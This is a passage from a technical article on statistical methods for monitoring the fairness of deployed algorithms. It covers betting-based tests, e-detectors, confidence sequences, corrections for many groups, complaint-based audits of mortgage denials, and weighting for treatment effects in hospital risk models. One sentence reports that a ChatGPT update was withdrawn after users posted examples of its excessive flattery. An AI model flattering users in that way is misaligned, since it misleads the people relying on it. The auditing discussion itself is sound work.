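The constant omitted by "of order" also multiplies n, so the bound allows a late gap to take longer to detect than an early one. The proof in the appendix guarantees detection only after a further delay that can be as long as the fair period. If a gap begins in round 10,000, detection might not be guaranteed until round 20,000.

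One of the two reasons for the delay is that wealth tends to shrink while the system is fair, like the total in a Wald test that never restarts. A constant bet of 0.3 would typically leave less than a ten-billionth of the stake after 1,000 fair pairs with selection rates of 50%. Online Newton Step is far safer because its bets move towards zero when there is nothing to win. After 10,000 such pairs, about half of them unequal, its wealth is still at least 1/5,000 of the stake.

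The second reason is that the algorithm now adjusts its bet slowly. After those 10,000 pairs, the denominator in the update is about 5,000, and one more unequal pair moves the bet by only about 0.0004. If the rates then change to 50% and 35%, the proven minimum wealth takes about 4,000 more pairs to reach 20, compared with 1,070 when the gap exists from the start. The experiment with 400 fair rounds was too short to show much of this slowdown.

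The test may also miss a gap that closes. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee an alarm only if the gap persists, though a long enough temporary gap will usually trigger one. If an engineer reverts a faulty update after two months, wealth may rise to 10 and then drift back down, so the test would never raise an alarm about the people the software rejected in those months.

A third limitation is that the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers only one test, however long it runs. If the test raises an alarm and the company repairs its model, the auditor has to start a new test with a new stake and a new 5% limit. Over ten tests in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 40%.

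### Restarting the bet

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with late changes by adding a new bettor every round, each with a stake of 1. Whoever starts when the gap begins has no losses to make up. If everyone places the same bet in a given round, the auditor doesn't have to follow each bettor separately. With L for the round's multiplier and M for everyone's combined wealth,

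M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1),

where the added 1 is the newcomer's stake. Another version follows only the richest bettor:

M_t = L_t × max(M_(t−1), 1).

On a logarithmic scale this is a CUSUM, with the logarithm of L in place of the reading minus its allowance.

After t rounds of a fair system, t bettors have started, each with an expected wealth of at most 1, so their expected combined wealth is at most t. If the auditor raises the alarm when the combined wealth reaches 1,000, the average number of rounds before a false alarm must be at least 1,000. The threshold is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the average run length, and the guarantee doesn't require assuming a normal distribution or estimating a baseline period. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined version over the richest-bettor one when both use this threshold, because it always raises the alarm at least as soon.

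The drawback is a higher threshold. A lender with 100 pairs a month who wants false alarms to be at least ten years apart on average must set the threshold at 12,000 instead of 20. With rates of 50% and 35% and a constant bet of 0.3, the richest bettor reaches it about 410 pairs after the gap begins, whether that is in the first month or the fifth year.

As a compromise, newcomers' stakes can shrink over time so that all the stakes ever placed add up to at most 1, which again keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. A late bettor then starts with very little, but the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the gap began. Saha and Ramdas (2026) prove this for one choice of stakes in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. In the lending example, each doubling of the fair period would add roughly 30 pairs to the delay.

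| Method | False alarms | Delay when a gap begins late |
|---|---|---|
| One bettor | At most 5% chance, ever | Guaranteed only to be no longer than the fair period, once that period is long |
| New bettors with shrinking stakes | At most 5% chance, ever | Grows with the logarithm of the fair period |
| New bettors with full stakes | Average run length at least equal to the threshold | Does not grow |

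Choosing the bets is harder with restarts. Sharing one Online Newton Step among all bettors makes new ones slow to react, while running a separate copy for each adds computation every round. Shin and colleagues instead average several e-detectors with different bets, which gives another valid e-detector. They demonstrated the method on eight seasons of scores from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. With a threshold of 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

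An average run length can be misleading on its own, because a chart that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time and otherwise runs for 20 years still averages about ten years. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves a sharper guarantee for e-detectors that rules this out. With a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm in the first t rounds is at most t/b. For the lender with 100 pairs a month and a threshold of 12,000, that is at most 10% in the first year.

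In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) found the shortest detection delay possible when the required average run length, the average time until a false alarm, is very large. This delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, and their detector achieves it for data within fixed bounds, such as yes-or-no decisions. In the lending example, making false alarms ten times rarer should add only about 100 pairs to the delay.

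Saha and Ramdas also built detectors for a change from an unknown earlier level, which need no separate baseline period. A hospital could use one to detect when an existing gap between groups of patients widens. Like a chart centered on past results, it would not flag a gap that was there from the start. Saha and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data, and neither they nor Shin and colleagues used it to monitor fairness.

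Restarts can also help in audits where each case is expensive to check. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor choose each case based on earlier results, for example to focus on a group of patients for whom an AI system seems to fail. The auditor bets that the system performs below a set standard for the chosen group. Some versions restart the bet, so rounds spent on the wrong group need not count against later ones. Some of the audits reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Such an audit can show that a group gets poor results, but not that another group gets better ones. A system may also pass because the auditor didn't think to check the group it fails.

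### How large is the gap?

Wealth measures only the strength of the evidence. A confidence sequence estimates the size of the gap with an interval after every round, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true gap is at least 95%.

The construction uses many bets at once. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which uses it to audit a classifier's scores, runs two bets against each candidate value m. For a gap between groups, the multipliers would be

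1 + λ(Y⁰ − Y¹ − m) and 1 − λ(Y⁰ − Y¹ − m),

with λ never negative. One bet wins if the true gap is larger than m and the other if it is smaller. The interval contains every m for which neither bet has reached the threshold, which is 40 for a 95% guarantee. The true gap is among the candidates, and by Ville's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that either of its bets ever reaches 40. So there is at most a 5% chance that the interval ever leaves it out.

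Suppose that after 1,000 pairs the measured rates are 50% and 35%. An ordinary 95% interval for the gap is 15 ± 4.3 percentage points, but it is valid only if the auditor planned to look at exactly that point. A confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at 1,000 pairs gives about 15 ± 6.6, which is about 50% wider but remains valid whenever the auditor looks.

How fast the intervals narrow depends on the construction. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), the width shrinks in proportion to √(log log t / t), barely slower than the usual 1/√t. The slowdown is larger for the monitors of Henzinger and colleagues, whose uniform intervals are wider than the pointwise ones by a factor of log t.

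Intervals also let an auditor conclude that a system is acceptable. In a test of exact equality, low wealth can mean either that the system is fair or that there is too little data. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can report a violation once the whole interval lies above the tolerance, and compliance once the whole interval lies within the tolerance in both directions. In the example above, the interval from 8.4 to 21.6 rules out a gap of 5 points or less. The guarantee holds even if a regulator picks the tolerance after seeing the interval.

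*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* describes a different test that can reach the same two conclusions. The test compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance with how well they fit a larger gap, and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit. The researchers don't claim exact error guarantees for these limits. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often used up its allowed queries without reaching either limit. More elaborate statistics can't fully solve this problem, because telling a gap of 6 points from a tolerance of 5 takes roughly 225 times as much data as telling a gap of 15 points from zero.

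Drift also affects confidence sequences, because an interval built from all the data estimates the average gap so far. After 10,000 fair pairs and 1,000 pairs with a gap of 15 points, that average is 1.4 points. To estimate the current gap, an auditor can start a new sequence after each model update, and each sequence has its own 5% chance of error.

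## Searching many groups: mortgage denials and medical images

The betting test of Chugg and colleagues compares two groups that the auditor picks in advance. But a lender's applicants belong to many groups, defined by race, sex, age and combinations of these, and nobody knows beforehand which groups a faulty model will harm. Testing every group makes false alarms more likely, just as peeking does. If an auditor runs 115 independent tests on a fair system, each with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.7%.

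### Testing complaints as they arrive

Dai and colleagues designed their test for an outsider who can't see a company's decisions. It uses complaints, which arrive one at a time. Besides the complaints, the analyst needs to know only each group's share of everyone who dealt with the system. The analyst then tests whether a group's share of the complaints is more than β times that share. With β = 1.2, the analyst looks for evidence that a group making up 10% of a lender's applicants files more than 12% of the complaints.

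Write μ for the group's share of applicants, and let X be 1 if a complaint comes from the group and 0 otherwise. Each complaint multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(X − βμ),

with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, a bet of 0.5 multiplies wealth by 1.44 when the complaint comes from the group and by 0.94 when it doesn't. If exactly 12% of complaints come from the group, the average multiplier is 1. A separate bet runs for every group, and a complaint from a Black woman of 30 counts as X = 1 for each group she belongs to.

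To account for the number of groups, Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate equally among the tests. With 115 groups and an overall rate of 10%, the wealth for any one group has to reach 1,150 instead of 10. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction works however much the groups overlap.

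The higher threshold delays detection less than its size suggests, because wealth compounds. In the earlier example with selection rates of 50% and 35%, a bettor who knew the rates needed about 130 pairs of applicants to reach a wealth of 20. With 115 groups, the threshold is 2,300, and the bettor would need about 340 pairs to reach it. Searching ten times as many groups would add another 100 pairs.

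### From complaints to harm

A group can file more than its share of complaints because the system harms it more often or because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two with a short calculation. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of complaints divided by its share of applicants equals its complaint rate divided by the average complaint rate. A complaint rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of complaints per harmed person. So

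over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to complain,

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and readiness to complain is complaints per harmed person, again compared with the average. If the analyst can assume that no group's readiness is more than b times the average, then over-representation of at least β implies a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if a group is over-represented by a factor of 1.75 and b is 1.25, its members suffer the harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

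The assumption is essential because if b could be 2, the same complaints would be compatible with a relative risk of 0.875, meaning the system harms the group less than average. The analyst can't determine b from complaint data alone, because the data include only people who complained.

The calculation also protects only against false accusations, not against missed harm. Suppose a group suffers 1.8 times the average harm, but its members are half as likely as average to complain when harmed. Its share of complaints is then 0.9 times its share of applicants, and the test won't flag it, however long it runs. People who distrust the authorities, or don't know that software made the decision, may well be in this position.

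The analyst also needs an accurate figure for the group's share of applicants. If the true share is 12% and the analyst believes it is 10%, the group looks over-represented by a factor of 1.2 even when nothing is wrong. American mortgage lenders, unlike most employers, have to publish data on their applicants, which makes the share easy to calculate.

### The mortgage experiment

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 2019 mortgage data that journalists at The Markup had used to investigate racial disparities in lending. They kept applications for conventional loans at three of the largest lenders, which left 183,000 denied applicants, and formed 115 groups from race, sex and age. They wanted to detect the harm of denying a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio.

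The researchers simulated complaints about real denials. In the most favorable scenario, which they call correlated, denied applicants with healthy debt ratios complained 90% of the time, falling to 50%, 30% and 10% as the ratios worsened. The researchers put the complaints in 100 random orders and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The table shows the average number of complaints before the first alarm in this scenario.

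| β | Betting test | Finite-sample Z-test | Approximate Z-test | True relative risk of the first group the betting test flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 2,002 | 85 | 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 4,306 | 316 | 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 11,755 | 886 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | No alarm within 40,000 | 4,959 | 1.98 |

At β = 1.8, one of the 100 runs of the betting test also reached 40,000 complaints without an alarm. (One sentence in the paper describes the finite-sample Z-test as faster than betting, but the results show the opposite in every setting.)

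Both Z-tests count a group's complaints and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a wide enough margin. The finite-sample version sets the margin as if each group made up half of all complaints, which is when the count varies most. For a group expected to file 1.2% of complaints, this margin is 4.6 times as wide as necessary. The approximate version uses the group's actual variability, but its false alarm guarantee holds only in large samples, so the researchers had to block its alarms before the fiftieth complaint. It also tended to flag groups that had suffered less harm.

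Detecting a disparity takes more complaints when β is higher, because the gap to detect is smaller. If a group's share of complaints is twice its share of applicants, the ratio of 2 is well above a threshold of 1.2 but only slightly above 1.8. For a small group, even a bettor who knew the rates would need about 20 times as many complaints at the higher threshold. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later. Reusing the same complaints is valid because a group that isn't over-represented by a factor of 1.2 can't be over-represented by a factor of 1.8 either.

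The flagged groups had usually suffered much more harm than the formula guaranteed. In the correlated scenario, one group's readiness to complain was 1.4 times the average, so an alarm at β = 1.2 guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 0.86. When the researchers reversed the pattern and made people with heavy debts the most likely to complain, the highest readiness was 2.7 times the average and the guarantee fell to 0.44. The betting test still flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.65, and did so sooner, after 403 complaints. An analyst working with real complaints could not have checked whether the harm exceeded the guarantee.

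The experiment's definition of harm is flawed, though, because it counts denied applicants with healthy debt ratios as a share of the whole group. A group can have a higher harm rate just because more of its members have healthy ratios. Suppose two equally large groups apply, and the lender denies 20% of the applicants with healthy ratios in each. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have healthy ratios, the harm rates are 12% and 8%. The first group has a relative risk of 1.2 even though the lender treated applicants with healthy ratios the same in both groups.

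How long a real system would take depends on how many people complain. If one in a thousand denied applicants complained, these lenders would generate about 183 complaints a year, and 638 complaints would take three and a half years to arrive.

Dai and colleagues also tested the real vaccine reports described earlier in their original order. They chose β = 2 because a group might plausibly file mistaken reports at up to twice the average rate of all reporting. The betting test, applied to 29 groups, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 for heart inflammation on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. However, Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for when they ran the test.

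Nobody yet seems to run such a reporting system for AI on a large scale, and Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, know of no public one in mainstream use. They give a hypothetical example in which a nonprofit collects complaints about a bank's loan software and uses them to begin a discrimination case. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news events about many different systems, so they can't be used to calculate a complaint rate for any one of them. Social media posts can sometimes reveal a problem with a single system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of its excessive flattery. A higher denial rate for one group of borrowers is less likely to be noticed this way, because it doesn't affect every user or make for entertaining posts, as the flattery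 did. New York's hiring law, which relied on complaints and attracted few, suggests that a reporting system also needs active publicity.

### Combining evidence across groups

The Bonferroni rule depends only on the group with the most evidence. If a faulty update harms most groups slightly, each bet may grow slowly even though the bets together provide strong evidence of harm. Bharti and colleagues compared four ways to merge the bettors' wealth into one alarm for the whole system.

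The maximum rule is the same as the Bonferroni correction. The average rule takes the mean wealth across groups, and the product rule multiplies the groups' wealth together. The balanced rule adds half the average to half the product. These are the thresholds for ten groups at the 5% level, with two invented examples.

| Rule | Threshold | One group at 300, the others at 0.5 | All ten groups at 1.5 |
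|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 200 | 300 (alarm) | 1.5 |
| Average | 20 | 30.5 (alarm) | 1.5 |
| Product | 20 | 0.6 | 57.7 (alarm) |
| Balanced | 20 | 15.5 | 29.6 (alarm) |

The product is powerful when every group contributes a little evidence, but nine bettors' small losses can cancel one bettor's large gain. The average can't fall below a tenth of the largest wealth, so with the same bets it always raises the alarm at least as soon as the maximum does. The balanced rule hedges between the product and the average. In the first example, it hasn't yet reached its threshold, but will once the harmed group's wealth grows by about another third. At worst, its alarm is delayed until the average or the product doubles, which takes about 30 pairs in the lending example.

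Bharti and colleagues proved upper limits on the expected time to an alarm. When a single group is affected, the limit for the product grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, while the limits for the other rules grow only with the logarithm of that number. When all k groups are affected, the part of the product's limit that depends on the false alarm level shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The limit also includes the time needed to learn how to bet in each group, which doesn't shrink, so an alarm won't necessarily come a hundred times sooner when a hundred groups are affected.

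In a simulation with 250 data streams, the product rule raised no alarm within 1,000 rounds when only a few streams were affected. (The paper gives the share as 5% in one place and 1% in another.) With 30% affected, all four rules took about equally long, and wealth typically crossed the threshold after 140 to 200 rounds. With 75% affected, the product and balanced rules typically needed at most about 50 rounds, and the other two took longer.

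The researchers then tested ConceptCLIP, an AI model that classifies medical images without special training for each task. The ten groups were types of image, such as chest X-rays and mammograms, rather than groups of patients. For each type, they bet on whether the model's predictions were too high or too low on average. The model overstated the probability of a tumor by 31 percentage points in brain CT scans and understated it by 19 points in mammograms. Eight of the ten types had an error of at least 5 points.

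With so many types affected, the product and balanced rules raised the alarm first. The researchers then corrected the predictions for every type except colon endoscopy, where they were still about 9 points too low. This time the maximum and average rules raised the alarm first, the balanced rule soon after, and the product rule later. Each comparison used 1,000 runs on existing images, at a false alarm level of 1%. A fairness monitor could use the same rules by betting on the gap between two groups of patients in each stream, but the experiment didn't test this.

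### Overlapping groups

The product rule requires the streams to be independent, and streams from different demographic groups often aren't. Suppose an auditor accidentally enters the same stream twice. If the system is fair, each round is equally likely to multiply a bettor's wealth in that stream by 1.5 or by 0.5, so the average multiplier is 1. With two copies, the combined wealth is multiplied by 2.25 or by 0.25, which averages 1.25. Average combined wealth therefore grows by 25% a round even though the system is fair, and the false alarm guarantee no longer holds.

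Overlapping groups cause a milder version of this, because one decision about a Black woman enters the bets for Black applicants, for women and for Black women. Groups that don't overlap can also be linked. If the auditor compares nine groups with White men and uses the same White man's result in all nine bets, an unusual run of results among White men will move all nine together. The balanced rule includes the product, so it has the same weakness. The average is safe in both cases, because an average of fair bets is fair even when they win and lose together.

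An alarm from the average or the product also doesn't identify the harmed group. It is evidence that the system is unfair to at least one group, which may be enough for an engineer to pause an update. But a rejected applicant's lawyer has to know which group the system harmed. The maximum rule can identify harmed groups, because when a group's wealth reaches the Bonferroni threshold, the evidence for that group is sufficient on its own.

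An auditor who uses the average can name a group if the average reaches 20 in every set of groups that includes it. In the first example above, adding groups with a wealth of 0.5 lowers the average, so the set of all ten has the lowest average, 30.5. The auditor can therefore name the group at 300, with at most a 5% chance of ever naming any group wrongly.

### Allowing a few false flags

When an auditor tests hundreds of groups, keeping the chance of even one false flag small can leave many harmed groups undetected. An auditor who only wants a list of groups to investigate may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false.

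The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to fairness tests. Each group's p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system is fair. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times α/m, and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, with the other six above 0.05. At the 5% level (α = 0.05), the limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni applies the limit of 0.005 to every group and flags only the first.

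Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, combine this procedure with tests that allow a tolerance. Their proof that the combination controls false flags covers only large samples and groups that don't overlap, so it doesn't cover a list that contains women, Black applicants and Black women.

Tang and colleagues also argue that formal findings and early warnings need different tests. Their test for formal findings has a false alarm rate of at most 5% in large samples, even when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. For early warnings they accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations, which is sensible, but their method is inefficient. It splits a group's data into two halves and treats a difference between the halves as evidence, although any such difference is due to chance. With their settings, the more sensitive of the two warning tests has a false alarm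 rate of 5% when the true gap is well within the tolerance and 12.6% when it is at the edge. By their own formulas, an ordinary one-sided test set at 12.6% would have the same rate at the edge, fewer false alarms well within the tolerance and more power against real violations.

All of these procedures assume that the auditor looks once. When an auditor watches many groups over time, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its stated false discovery rate, even if each p-value remains valid whenever the auditor stops. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) gives an example in which two such p-values are independent of each other at every fixed time, but the auditor decides when to stop by looking at both.

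Wealth avoids this problem under one condition. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, sort the groups from the highest wealth to the lowest and find the largest number g for which the g-th group has a wealth of at least

(number of groups) / (g × α).

The auditor flags the g groups with the most wealth, provided each has enough. With ten groups at the 5% level, a group needs a wealth of 200 to be flagged alone, two groups need 100 each, and four need 50 each. The auditor can update the list of flagged groups after every decision and stop at any time, for example when the list first contains three groups, and the expected share of false flags on it is still at most 5%.

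The condition is that each bet must be fair given what the auditor knows about all the groups, not only the group being bet on. Suppose that stream B records the same decisions as stream A, but a month late. To someone who watches only B, a bet that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance is fair. An auditor who also watches A knows the outcome in advance and can stop before a loss and continue before a gain, which raises average wealth from 1 to 1.25. Wang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if each new set of results depends on the past only through what the auditor can observe about the current cases. As with a single bet, this assumption could fail if people apply more than once.

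The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list when the auditor stops, so a company that acts on every monthly version may respond to more false flags than the 5% limit allows.

### How small is too small?

None of these corrections adds data about a small group, so the delay depends mainly on how many of the group's own cases the auditor has seen. The table gives approximate figures for the complaint test with 115 groups, β = 1.2 and a 10% false alarm level. It assumes that a group's share of complaints is twice its share of applicants and that the bettor knows the rates.

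| Group's share of applicants | Complaints before the alarm | Complaints from the group itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 54 |
| 1% | 3,100 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 63 |

The group itself has to contribute about 60 complaints in each case. So if the system harms two groups to the same degree, the test tends to find the larger one first, as Dai and colleagues point out. Direct tests of selection rates behave the same way. If a search of 115 groups needs 340 pairs, it takes 17 months for a group with 20 applicants a month and 14 years for a group with two.

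An audit can at least report how large a gap it could have detected. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose the test according to the amount of data. They use a standard large-sample test, like the z-test, if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected both in the group and among everyone else. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, revises this using the data and draws thousands of plausible values for the gap. The Bayesian test flags the group if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

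From this they calculate the smallest number of rejections that would count as evidence in a group of a given size.

| Overall rejection rate | Group size | Rejections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

The last row matters most for hiring, where employers reject nearly everyone. With a 90% rejection rate, a group of 34 people would provide too little evidence even if the software rejected all of them. A fair system has a 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, chance of rejecting 35 people in a row. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the area below these minimums a "no-power zone".

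For very small groups, the Bayesian test is less strict than its 95% level suggests. A fair system with a 30% rejection rate will reject at least six people in a group of ten about 4.7% of the time, nearly double the 2.5% that an ordinary two-sided test would allow in that direction. An auditor who searches many tiny groups should therefore expect some extra false flags. The test also assumes that the data are checked only once, so it needs a further correction before auditors can use it for monitoring.

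Even so, the test clearly improves on a fixed limit. Ferrara and colleagues compared it with a limit of 10 percentage points on two standard datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on census incomes, each split at random 20 times. For one small group of defendants, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence. In the census data, the fixed limit missed a statistically clear gap for a large group because the gap was below 10 points.

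*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns such tests into a score, the "significant excess", which counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If the measured gap is 15 points and the interval is ±10, the excess is 5 points. If the interval is ±20, the excess is zero. The score has the advantage of measuring severity, but a zero can mean either that the system is fair or that there is too little data. A company could therefore lower its score by collecting less data or dividing its applicants into smaller groups.

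The paper also uses a related measure of evidence to train models, so that training mostly corrects the gaps with strong evidence behind them. This keeps a model from losing accuracy by correcting for random noise, but it could also leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected. New York's rule allowing auditors to omit small categories has a similar effect.

### Borrowing data from other groups

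Hierarchical models offer a way to say more about small groups by assuming that groups resemble one another. They pull each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, and pull hardest on the smallest groups. In a simple version,

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate,

w = τ² / (τ² + v/n),

where n is the group's size, v is the variance of a single decision and τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups.

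Suppose the overall selection rate is 50%, so v is about 0.25, and group rates typically differ from it by 5 percentage points. If a group of 20 applicants has a measured rate of 35%, w is 1/6 and the model estimates the group's rate at 47.5%. This raises the ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate from 0.70 to 0.95. The adjustment prevents a false alarm if the low measured rate was due to chance, but it hides a serious disparity if the group's true rate is that low. With 500 applicants and the same measured rate, w would be 5/6 and the estimate would be 37.5%, which still shows the disparity.

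On average, this kind of borrowing makes estimates more accurate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found large improvements with three different methods, compared with measuring each group separately. But the average includes many ordinary groups, and the purpose of a disparity monitor is to find the exceptions. According to *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), a study of clinical trials, the bias is likely to be larger for groups that differ from the population.

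*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulates trials of a drug that works in general but has no effect in one subgroup. Estimating the effect from that subgroup alone gave the right answer on average. Applying the whole population's result to the subgroup made the drug appear to cut the subgroup's risk by about 32%, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 15% of the time. One hierarchical model reduced the false benefit to about 9%, and its intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time.

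The same model was better at finding the subgroup where the drug failed, ranking it worst in 63% of simulations, compared with 51% when the researchers measured every subgroup separately. The separate estimates were noisy, which often made another subgroup look worse. An auditor could use a hierarchical model to decide which groups to investigate, and publish the separate figures alongside it so that a real gap stays visible.

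A betting test can borrow information from other groups more safely, because the auditor can use their past results to choose the bet instead of adding them to the evidence. If a model update has already harmed several groups, the auditor can start with a bet of 0.3 for a small group rather than learn the bet from scratch. The false alarm guarantee still holds, provided the bet is fair given the results from all groups. But even with a perfect starting bet, the test in the lending example needs about 130 pairs, and a group with two applicants a month would take more than five years to supply them.

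## A hospital risk model that changes the outcomes it is judged by

The control charts and betting tests described so far use recorded outcomes without adjustment. But in medicine, a prediction often leads to a treatment that prevents the predicted event, an effect researchers call performativity. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced hospital deaths by making doctors more likely to give high-risk patients antibiotics. If the antibiotics prevent septic shock, the patient's records show a high-risk prediction and no septic shock, which looks like a mistake by the model.

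### How treatment creates and hides gaps

Suppose a model flags patients who are likely to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Doctors can arrange a follow-up appointment for a flagged patient, which lowers the risk of return by 25 percentage points. They do so for 80% of flagged patients in group A but only 40% of those in group B. The table shows two invented cases.

| Case | Group | Would return without an appointment | Get an appointment | Actually return |
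|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equally good for both | A | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| | B | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Model worse for group B | A | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| | B | 40% | 40% | 30% |

In the first case, the model looks less accurate for group A only because group A gets more care. In the second, the records show no gap even though the model is less accurate for group B, where more of the people it flags would have been fine anyway.

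The measured gap can also change because care changes, even if the model stays the same. If doctors in the first case start arranging appointments for 80% of group B too, the gap falls from 10 points to zero. On a control chart, the model would appear to become fairer.

### What the hospital could monitor

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) works through a hypothetical model of this kind, which predicts each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days, once with a follow-up appointment and once without. The hospital originally judged the model by two averages: the positive predictive value, which is the share of high-risk predictions that come true, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of low-risk predictions that come true. Both refer to what would happen under a given treatment, so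 they can differ from the rates in the hospital's records.

The simplest criterion requires these averages to stay above set thresholds. It is easy for doctors to understand, but it can miss one group's results getting worse while another's improve. A stricter criterion sets separate thresholds for each subgroup, which requires more data before launch and a chart that allows for testing several groups. Thresholds based on the model's initial performance would also miss an existing gap, as a chart centered on past results does.

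The strictest criterion forbids overconfidence for any kind of patient. A prediction above 50% may not exceed the true risk by more than a small tolerance, and a prediction below 50% may not fall short of it by more than the same tolerance. Errors in the other direction are allowed. If the model predicts a 60% risk for a group whose true risk is 90%, it passes, even though doctors may give those patients too low a priority.

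### The naive chart and the weighted chart

Suppose the model flags 200 patients a month. Half are frail and would have a 70% risk of returning if they got no appointment. The other half would have a 30% risk, so the model's positive predictive value without appointments is 50%. Doctors arrange appointments for 90% of the frail patients and 50% of the others.

| Flagged patients | Number | No appointment | Of these, returned | Weight | Weighted returns |
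|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 100 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 70 |
| Others | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 22 | | 100 |

A naive CUSUM uses the 60 patients without appointments and doesn't adjust for how they were selected. Only 22 of them (37%) returned, because doctors had already given appointments to most of the frail patients. If the hospital's threshold is 48%, the chart rises by 0.48 × 60 − 22, or 6.8, every month and eventually raises a false alarm.

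Inverse probability weighting corrects for the doctors' choices. A frail patient has a 10% chance of going without an appointment, so each one who does gets a weight of 1/0.10 = 10 and stands in for ten frail patients. The weighted returns add up to 100 out of 200, which is the correct 50%. For each flagged patient, the weighted CUSUM adds

c − (1/p if the patient had no appointment and returned, otherwise 0),

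where c is the threshold and p is the patient's chance of going without an appointment. In the example, the month's total is 96 − 100 = −4, so the chart tends to stay low.

The correction makes the chart much noisier. Most patients add 0.48, but each frail patient who returns without an appointment subtracts 9.52. The standard error of the monthly estimate is about 13 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if nobody had an appointment. The hospital would need about 14 times as many patients to bring the error back down to 3.5 points.

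The weights also depend on two assumptions about treatment. The first, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If doctors arrange appointments for all frail patients, there are no outcomes for frail patients without appointments, and weighting can't replace them. Positivity is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors then have more reason to act on its predictions.

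Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded information, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how the patient would fare. This assumption fails if doctors favor patients who live alone and the records don't show who lives alone. The hospital can't verify the assumption from its data, but can make it true by randomizing treatment with known probabilities.

A chart for overconfidence needs no weights, because it compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk for the treatment that the patient received.

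| What the chart tracks | Requirements if doctors choose the treatment | Requirements if the hospital randomizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Positivity, exchangeability and a study of treatment patterns | Positivity |
| Predictive values by subgroup | Positivity, exchangeability and a study of treatment patterns | Positivity |
| Overconfidence | Exchangeability | Neither assumption |

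### Why the weights go out of date

The hospital can't calculate the weights from records made before launch, because the model's predictions change which patients doctors treat. Feng and colleagues therefore require a pre-monitoring study, in which doctors use the model and the hospital learns how they respond to it. The weighted chart starts only after this study, so it can't catch a fault during the model's first weeks or months.

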